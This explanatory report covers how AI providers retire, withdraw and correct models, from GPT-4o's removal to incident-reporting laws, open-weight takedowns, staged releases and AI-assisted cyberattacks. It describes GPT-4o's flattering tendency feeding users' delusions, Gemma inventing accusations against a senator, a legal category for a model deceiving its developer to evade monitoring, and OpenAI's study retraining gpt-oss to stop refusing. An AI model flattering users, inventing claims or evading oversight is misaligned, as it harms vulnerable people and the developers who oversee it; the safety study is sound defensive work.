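Some software developers stay on dated versions of OpenAI's models, which do not change when ChatGPT does. This protects them from a bad update like the one in April 2025 and makes their own products more predictable, but they don't benefit from improvements to the latest model until they switch. OpenAI can eventually force them to switch by shutting down the old version.

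### Why GPT-4o was hard to retire

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. Thousands of people protested within hours, many under the hashtag #Keep4o. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company had "totally screwed up" the launch (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*). Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever removed it again (VentureBeat, *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*).

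In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analyzed 1,482 English-language posts from nine days of the protest. About 27 percent expressed an emotional attachment to GPT-4o, and 13 percent described depending on it for work. These posts came from only 381 accounts on X, so they are better evidence of why people protested than of what most ChatGPT users wanted.

The two kinds of dependence call for different treatment. A designer who spent a year learning how to get good ideas out of GPT-4o mostly needs time to test a replacement. Lai quotes one creative professional who called its loss without notice a "huge blow to business". More notice or a gentler replacement may not help someone who thinks of the model as a friend. Wu, who collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026, argues that a newer version can be a technical successor without replacing what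 users valued in the old one.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, 15 days later. It said that newer models had gained some of GPT-4o's warmth and creativity, and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day (OpenAI, 2026). Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, put that at about 100,000 people, while To Vima reported that it could mean hundreds of thousands. The percentage probably understates the demand, because only paying customers could use GPT-4o by then, and they had to pick it from a submenu for every new chat.

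People briefed on the decision gave The Wall Street Journal another reason. OpenAI officials had said in internal meetings that they found it difficult to contain the model's potential for harm. A California judge had recently consolidated 13 lawsuits involving ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide, suffered mental breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed someone. A victims' group, the Human Line Project, had collected about 300 cases of delusions linked to chatbots, most of them involving GPT-4o.

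GPT-4o was the default model in the most popular chatbot for over a year, so it would account for many of the cases even if every model were equally risky. These figures therefore do not prove that it was more dangerous than other models. But a model that tends to agree with people could plausibly make a delusion worse, and OpenAI knew from at least April 2025 that GPT-4o had this tendency.

Some users say that GPT-4o helped them through a crisis. One man told The Wall Street Journal that it had talked him out of a suicide attempt. If these accounts are right, removing the model abruptly could hurt the vulnerable people OpenAI wanted to protect. But *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model built for emotional closeness can lead its users to fight its removal. If so, their loyalty is poor evidence that the model is safe to keep. A provider could reduce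 both risks by limiting the most harmful conversations immediately and phasing out the model over several months, with help for people who find the change hard. OpenAI did some of this when it began moving sensitive conversations to other models.

Since February, developers have still been able to use two 2024 versions of GPT-4o through the API. OpenAI plans to shut these versions down on 14 January 2027. It gave three months' notice, although its policy promises at least six months for generally available models unless safety or legal compliance requires less. Some developers may be able to keep a retired model running longer by paying for dedicated computers.

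Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that some users had used the API to build substitutes for the ChatGPT version, but they could not reproduce it exactly. The API version that followed ChatGPT's GPT-4o closed on 17 February 2026, and OpenAI never released a dated copy of that later model, according to Wu. Anything still running on the two remaining versions will stop working when OpenAI switches them off.

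OpenAI was able to reverse the April update within days partly because nobody had had time to rely on it. By August, when the company withdrew GPT-4o itself, people had been using the model for 15 months. OpenAI had the same technical control both times, but the second withdrawal was much harder on users.

### What providers must report

No regulator required OpenAI to publish its two accounts of the April update. Newer laws require AI developers to report some incidents, but mostly failures much more dramatic than this one.

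California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act in March 2026, and it will take effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The European Union's AI Act also regulates general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Of these, it requires incident reporting only for the most capable, which it calls models with systemic risk.

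| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | The same, if someone develops, deploys or operates them in New York | General-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
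| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after determining, or having good reason to believe, that an incident has occurred | "Without undue delay" |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Both states also require a developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours of discovering an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In the EU, providers that sign a voluntary code of practice published in 2025 have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

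The deadlines in California and New York start at different moments. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, New York's 72 hours begin once a developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has happened. A company therefore can't gain time by delaying its formal conclusion, whereas a carmaker can when deciding whether a fault is a safety defect.

The definition of an incident matters even more than the deadline. The text of the California law, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

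- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk leads to actual harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely.

Under this law, a catastrophic risk involves killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The flattering update would almost certainly not have counted under any of the four. Flattery may harm many people, but one conversation at a time, and OpenAI never lost control of the model.

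The EU's definition is broader. It includes a single death or serious harm to one person's health if an AI system led to it directly or indirectly. A provider that learned of a suicide linked to its chatbot might therefore have to report it, though the link could be hard to establish.

The public may not learn much from these reports. California exempts them from its public records law and will publish only anonymous summaries each year, starting in 2027. Confidentiality may encourage developers to be frank, and some details could help attackers. But outside researchers will be unable to compare incidents as journalists have compared Tesla's crash reports.

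### Developers who cannot see how people use their models

The two state laws work best when a provider keeps logs and reads them. California's deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident, and a developer whose model runs on other people's computers may never discover one. SB 53 covers such models because its definition of deploying a model includes letting others copy or modify it. The law also requires large developers to publish how they identify and respond to critical incidents, but it sets no minimum amount of monitoring, so a developer that sees little of what its users do will usually have few incidents to report. NHTSA has the same problem with carmakers that learn of crashes only from their customers.

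Reports from the public can fill part of this gap. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* links to a portal where anyone can report a critical incident. A hospital or a bank might notice an attack that the model's developer could not see. But the hospital or bank would first have to find out which model the attacker used, and the attacker is unlikely to disclose it.

An earlier draft of SB 53 dealt with control more directly. A California State Assembly committee added a requirement that developers disclose whether they could still shut down a model under their control in a critical incident. The final law's disclosure duties do not include this requirement. Developers could have met it with very little effort, and customers and emergency planners would have known in advance whether it was worth asking the developer to stop a model.

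The EU has gone further than either state on stopping a model. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and to fine a provider that refuses. OpenAI or Anthropic could comply by cutting off access to a hosted model, but the developer of an open-weight model could only stop offering downloads.

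## Open-weight models withdrawn after release

A developer that regrets releasing an open-weight model can delete the files from its own pages, but not other people's copies. Microsoft and the image-software company Runway have each taken down a model this way. Google removed one from a website it ran, but this did not affect copies people had already downloaded.

### WizardLM-2: deleted within hours

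On 15 April 2024, Microsoft announced WizardLM-2, a language model that its researchers in Asia had made by further training Mixtral 8x22B, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. Android Authority reported that Microsoft deleted it within hours from GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where developers share software and models. The team apologized the next day. It had not released a model for months, did not know the new release process well, and had "accidentally missed" toxicity testing, which checks how readily a model produces abusive text.

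As a safeguard against this kind of mistake, Microsoft's policies required a Deployment Safety Board to approve every model before publication, according to a press report summarized in Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024).

The model spread within a few hours. 404 Media reported that several people had downloaded it and re-uploaded it to the same two sites. OctoAI, a company that ran open models for its customers, had also put WizardLM-2 into service under the name "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned". OctoAI later published toxicity test results for the model, so its customers could get some of the information Microsoft should have had before the release.

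A model that missed a test would not necessarily have failed it. If WizardLM-2 had been a hosted model, Microsoft could have fixed the mistake in a few days by switching the model off, running the test and switching it back on. Because people already had the weights, Microsoft could do little even if the result was bad.

### Stable Diffusion 1.5: removed eight months after a warning

With funding from Stability AI, Runway created Stable Diffusion 1.5, a model that makes images from written descriptions (IEEE Spectrum, *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?*, 2024). On 20 December 2023, the Stanford researcher David Thiel reported finding many hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a collection of more than five billion captioned images that developers used to train image generators (Thiel, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training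 Data and Models*, 2023). Thiel wanted sharing sites to stop offering the older versions of Stable Diffusion, particularly those that people often used to make abusive images (Fortune, 2023).

Runway removed version 1.5 from Hugging Face at the end of August 2024. Thiel's team had called it the most popular model for generating explicit imagery, but Runway described the removal as a "planned deprecation" of research models it no longer maintained, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. It is unclear whether the warning prompted the removal. The group behind LAION-5B had by then cleaned up its dataset, which helps anyone who trains a new model on it but does not change models already trained.

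There is little direct evidence that copies survived. On Hugging Face, the user muhammad-mujtaba-ai posted a notice that Runway's page was gone and told people to "use other instead". But IEEE Spectrum had reported that Civitai also hosted the model, and people had had eight months since Thiel's warning to download it.

The delay mattered because the harm was continuing. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. Removing the official copy may still deter a few casual users, but someone who wants the model for this purpose will look for another copy.

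### Gemma: one model with two kinds of access

Google publishes the weights of its Gemma models and also runs Gemma on its own computers. People could once use the hosted version in AI Studio, a website for developers. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee found that Gemma had invented accusations of sexual misconduct against her, with links to news articles that did not exist, and she published a letter of complaint on 31 October 2025. Google announced late that day that it was removing Gemma from AI Studio, according to Whitwam (2025), in *Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator's complaint*.

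Google said non-developers had been asking Gemma factual questions in AI Studio, a use it had never intended (TechRadar's *Google shutters developer-only Gemma AI model*). It let developers keep using the model through the API (Android Authority's *Google's AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet*, 2025).

| Where Gemma ran | What Google did | What else Google could have done |
|---|---|---|
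| AI Studio | Ended access | Filter answers about crimes by named people |
| Google's API | Kept it open to developers | Filter answers or end access |
| Downloaded copies | Nothing | Publish a new version or a warning |

Google removed the model from its website within hours, but someone with a downloaded copy could ask it the same question about Blackburn the next day and perhaps get another invented scandal.

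Blackburn made a similar objection in a second letter on 19 November. Google had replied that such "hallucinations" were unavoidable in language models and that removing Gemma from AI Studio reduced the risk enough. She rejected both claims and said that more than 200 million people had downloaded Gemma (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2025). That figure probably counts downloads rather than people, and one developer may account for many of them, but the downloaded copies clearly mattered.

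Every language model sometimes invents facts, so even deleting every copy of Gemma would not have protected Blackburn from false claims generated by other models. Google's removal of Gemma from AI Studio was sensible because it kept the model away from some of the people most likely to believe its output. However, the model could still invent facts.

### What a developer can still do

After releasing the weights, a developer has several ways to limit the damage from a fault. All of them need someone else's cooperation.

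| Measure | Whom it reaches | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected version | Users who hear about it and install it | Users who keep the old version, and users of altered versions |
| Public warning | People who follow the developer or the news | Everyone else |
| Removal by a model-sharing site | New visitors to that site | People who have a copy or find one elsewhere |
| Withdrawal by a cloud host | That host's customers | People who run the model themselves |
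| Enforcement of license terms | Companies and people the developer can identify | Anonymous users and those willing to break the terms |

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a corrected version of a model helps only if the people who build on the model adopt it. Suppose a software firm has trained an open model further to answer patients' questions for a chain of clinics. When the original developer publishes a fix, the firm has to repeat its own training on the new version and test the result before the clinics benefit. Owners of altered openpilot software wait for a fix in much the same way. A fault in a popular model can also appear in hundreds of products at once, and the firm behind each product has to be persuaded to adopt the fix.

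Warnings are cheap, but unlike a carmaker, the developer usually has no list of owners to send them to.

Model-sharing sites can reach more people, because most users look for models on a few well-known sites. But thousands of language models with deliberately disabled safeguards are in circulation, and sites such as Hugging Face can struggle to find and remove the ones that break their rules, according to Casper and colleagues. A copy may also have a new name, as WizardLM-2 did at OctoAI. Researchers are developing methods to tell from the weights alone whether one model was derived from another, which could help a site find renamed copies.

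Sites do not always apply their rules evenly. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reported that Hugging Face had taken down models that imitated the Chinese president singing but kept similar models of Joe Biden. A Hugging Face co-founder justified one removal partly by citing the license terms of the underlying software. A license can therefore be useful even without a lawsuit, because it gives a site grounds to act.

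Cloud hosts have more influence over large models than small ones. Tse and colleagues note that the largest open models need a lot of computing power and technical skill to run. Many of their users therefore depend on a host. Smaller models often run on a home computer. A customer can also rent a machine and load the weights privately, in which case the host may not know which model is running. Inspecting every rented machine would expose the data of many businesses that had done nothing wrong.

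### Why some users want copies nobody can change

People choose open weights partly because the developer cannot control the model after release. The UK's AI Security Institute describes an open model as a dependable base that providers cannot change or withdraw (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). Users who protested when OpenAI removed GPT-4o could have kept it if they had had the weights, but they would also have kept its tendency to flatter them.

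Privacy is another reason to use open models. A hospital can summarize patients' notes with one on its own computers, so no records leave the building. It can also test one version thoroughly and rely on it for years. But it has to find faults itself, follow news about the model and install any fixes. A large hospital may have staff who can do this, though a small medical practice probably doesn't.

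Open weights also let outsiders examine a model in ways that an API does not allow, including for some research on how models work internally. According to Casper and colleagues, the Chinese company DeepSeek's release of its R1 model allowed independent safety research on a model close to the most capable ones of its time. Outsiders may notice a fault that the developer missed or preferred not to discuss. People can also adapt open models to languages and professions that the developer has little commercial reason to serve.

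### Perplexity's altered version of DeepSeek R1

An outsider can sometimes repair a model when its developer will not. In 2025 the American search company Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had trained to answer questions on subjects sensitive to the Chinese government, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The original tended to avoid these subjects, and DeepSeek was unlikely to change that itself because it has to follow Chinese law.

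Perplexity's fix reached only the people who chose to use its version. DeepSeek's original stayed in use, and anyone who had built a product on it had to decide whether to switch. But because both sets of weights were public, outsiders could ask both versions the same questions and compare the answers.

The same freedom lets people remove safeguards that protect others. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) cites Perplexity among the publishers of "uncensored" open models to show that people can train a model to stop refusing requests. An open-weight developer cannot let people train a model to answer questions about Chinese history while preventing them from training it to help someone build a weapon, though most readers would probably see a difference between the two.

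Repairing a model can weaken its safeguards. Tse and colleagues cite research in which further training on ordinary, harmless data had this effect. A company that alters an open model therefore needs to repeat the general safety tests as well as check that it fixed the original fault.

### Judging a release by the risk it adds

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argued that open models should be judged by their marginal risk, meaning the harm they make possible beyond what existing tools already allow. A model that writes convincing fraudulent emails adds little risk if free chatbots and older open models already write them just as well. Without this comparison, a regulator might restrict a model for giving information available in any public library, and lose the benefits of openness for almost no gain in safety.

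Tse and colleagues use this test in their framework, recommending the heaviest checks for open models that exceed the best closed ones and light checks for models well behind them. They also report that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools, so a developer may have little evidence for its assurance that its model adds little risk.

One objection is that small risks accumulate. Suppose each new open model makes attackers 10 percent more effective than the previous one did. Each release looks minor compared with the one before, but after ten releases attackers are about 2.6 times as effective as at the start. A developer could account for this by comparing its model with what was available two years ago as well as last month.

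Another objection is that comparing only the abilities of open and hosted models misses a difference in control. A hosted model may have the same abilities as an open one, but its provider keeps control of it after release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an international expert assessment published in February 2026, adds that attackers may be able to use open models to find weaknesses in similar closed models, so an open release could also increase the risk from closed systems.

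The result also depends on timing. AISI found that by mid-2026 the leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Releasing an open model that only matches the previous winter's closed models still ends the period when defenders could use those abilities and attackers had only restricted access to them.

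The idea of marginal risk still holds despite these objections. They mostly show that a developer has to make the comparison carefully and leave room for error, because it cannot reverse the decision.

### OpenAI's attempt to misuse its own model

OpenAI used the marginal-risk test before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues at the company wanted to know what a skilled attacker could do with the weights. A developer that tests only the version it plans to publish will see the model refuse dangerous requests, but an attacker can train those refusals away.

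The team therefore modified gpt-oss as an attacker might. It assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of over a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. It trained one version to stop refusing unsafe requests, and refusals fell to nearly zero. It also trained versions to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

Overall, the altered versions of gpt-oss were less capable than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" level of risk. A model reaches that level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. In OpenAI's own biology tests, the altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one test and lower on the others. In separate tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and roughly three to five points higher than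 DeepSeek R1 with web access. The team concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological risk but would not significantly advance what was already possible. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

OpenAI tested gpt-oss more severely than its open competitors, because it did not give the competitors the same additional training. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and its team could test only the methods it knew in 2025. A better method discovered later would work on every existing copy. According to Casper and colleagues, people download the larger gpt-oss model more than three million times a month from Hugging Face alone.

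The study is still a better basis for releasing a model than a record of the model's refusals. Few developers do anything similar. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported testing it against hostile retraining before release.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

A developer can also try to ensure that a model never learns the most dangerous material. *Deep Ignorance* (Kyle O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on biology. (A different O'Brien led the 2023 framework for correcting hosted models.) The researchers trained several models of identical design from scratch, some of them on filtered text. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens, which are words or fragments of words.

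The filter worked in two stages:

1. A program searched every document for terms connected with biological threats. It kept any document with fewer than two of them, which was about 92 percent of the main training text.
2. A small AI classifier could then read the remaining documents and restore the ones that looked harmless.

The strictest version skipped the second stage, the classifier, and removed every document the word search had flagged. This was simple, but it threw out a good deal of ordinary biology. Even with the classifier, filtering used less than 1 percent of the computing power needed for training.

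The researchers then tested the models on questions about biology that is related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself. They first had to fix the original multiple-choice test, because a model could score 46 percent just by choosing the longest answer, compared with 25 percent for random guessing among four choices. They removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and made another version that did not show the choices together.

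On the version without visible choices, the filtered models did about as well as random guessing, and their general abilities did not suffer. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps (rounds of adjustments to the weights) of hostile retraining on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what safeguards added after training had withstood.

That is a large improvement, but the researchers doubted that it was enough. Someone who can run a hundred training steps can usually run thousands more at little extra cost. The researchers thought good training material might be the greater obstacle, since the collection and tests they used had cost more than $200,000 to make. Filtering may therefore stop an amateur but only delay a well-funded group.

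The filtered models could also answer dangerous questions if someone gave them a document containing the answer. A second safeguard, which disrupts the way a model processes dangerous subjects, helped prevent this, but no combination of defenses held up when the researchers both retrained a model and gave it documents. The models were small by current standards, so larger ones may behave differently.

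OpenAI had less success with a milder approach. It roughly halved the text from several biology collections in gpt-oss's training data, but Wallace and colleagues found no substantial effect on the model's biology scores, perhaps because half of a very large collection is still enough to learn from.

Filtering seems to work better for specialized knowledge than for general behavior. Other researchers have found that removing offensive text from the training data does not reliably stop a model from producing it. So filtering might not have fixed the kind of fault that Microsoft's missed test was meant to find in WizardLM-2. It also would not have stopped Gemma from inventing accusations, since a model can do that without any training data about them. The case for filtering is stronger for image generators, because developers should remove images of child abuse from the training data whatever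 the effect on the model.

Work published in 2026 has not produced a safeguard that developers can rely on after release. Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems and report that the best safeguards added after training withstand only several hundred steps of attack by independent testers. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes built-in safeguards as promising but at an early stage. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns that releasing some models' weights might enable serious misuse, even with safeguards.

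### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can also delay publishing a model's weights, a step it cannot reverse. Tse and colleagues describe how the Chinese company Z.AI, which helped write their framework, did this with its model GLM-5.3. Selected security partners first tested the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then gave wider access, including through an API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

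In a staged release, the developer hosts the model before publishing its weights, and during that time it can still correct the model for everyone or cancel the release. A staged release would have given Microsoft time to notice the missing test on WizardLM-2. If Gemma had first been available only in AI Studio, Google might have learned how non-developers used it before anyone had a copy.

This approach is better at revealing accidents than deliberate misuse. An attacker who knows the weights will be released has little reason to experiment on a service where the developer can watch. Competition also makes waiting hard, since a developer may lose users to a company that publishes sooner. Under the framework, developers should suspend the release of a model that crosses certain risk thresholds. If they discover the danger only after releasing the weights, the framework leaves the response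 to sharing sites, hosts and others.

### Cyberattacks with open models and resold access

Attackers now use both open and hosted models. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* that there had been "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers used software that lets AI agents find and exploit weaknesses in a network. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, the NCSC attributed the low cost of these attacks largely to the wide availability of such software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

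In AISI's tests, running a long simulated attack on a company network cost about $85 with either of two hosted Claude models, an estimated $46 with the open model GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far in the attack, but at that price an attacker could afford dozens of attempts. The open models' safeguards hardly interfered with the tests.

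Illegal resellers weaken providers' control over hosted models, because the provider may see only the reseller's account. The provider can at least close that account, but attackers who run an open model on their own computers don't need one.

The NCSC's advice was therefore mostly for the organizations under attack. None of the weaknesses the agency had seen attackers exploit were new, and it said good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks. A company that removes a forgotten password or repairs an exposed server is protected whichever model the attacker uses. The current attack software is easy to detect because it generates so much activity, but the NCSC warned that future versions might be stealthier.
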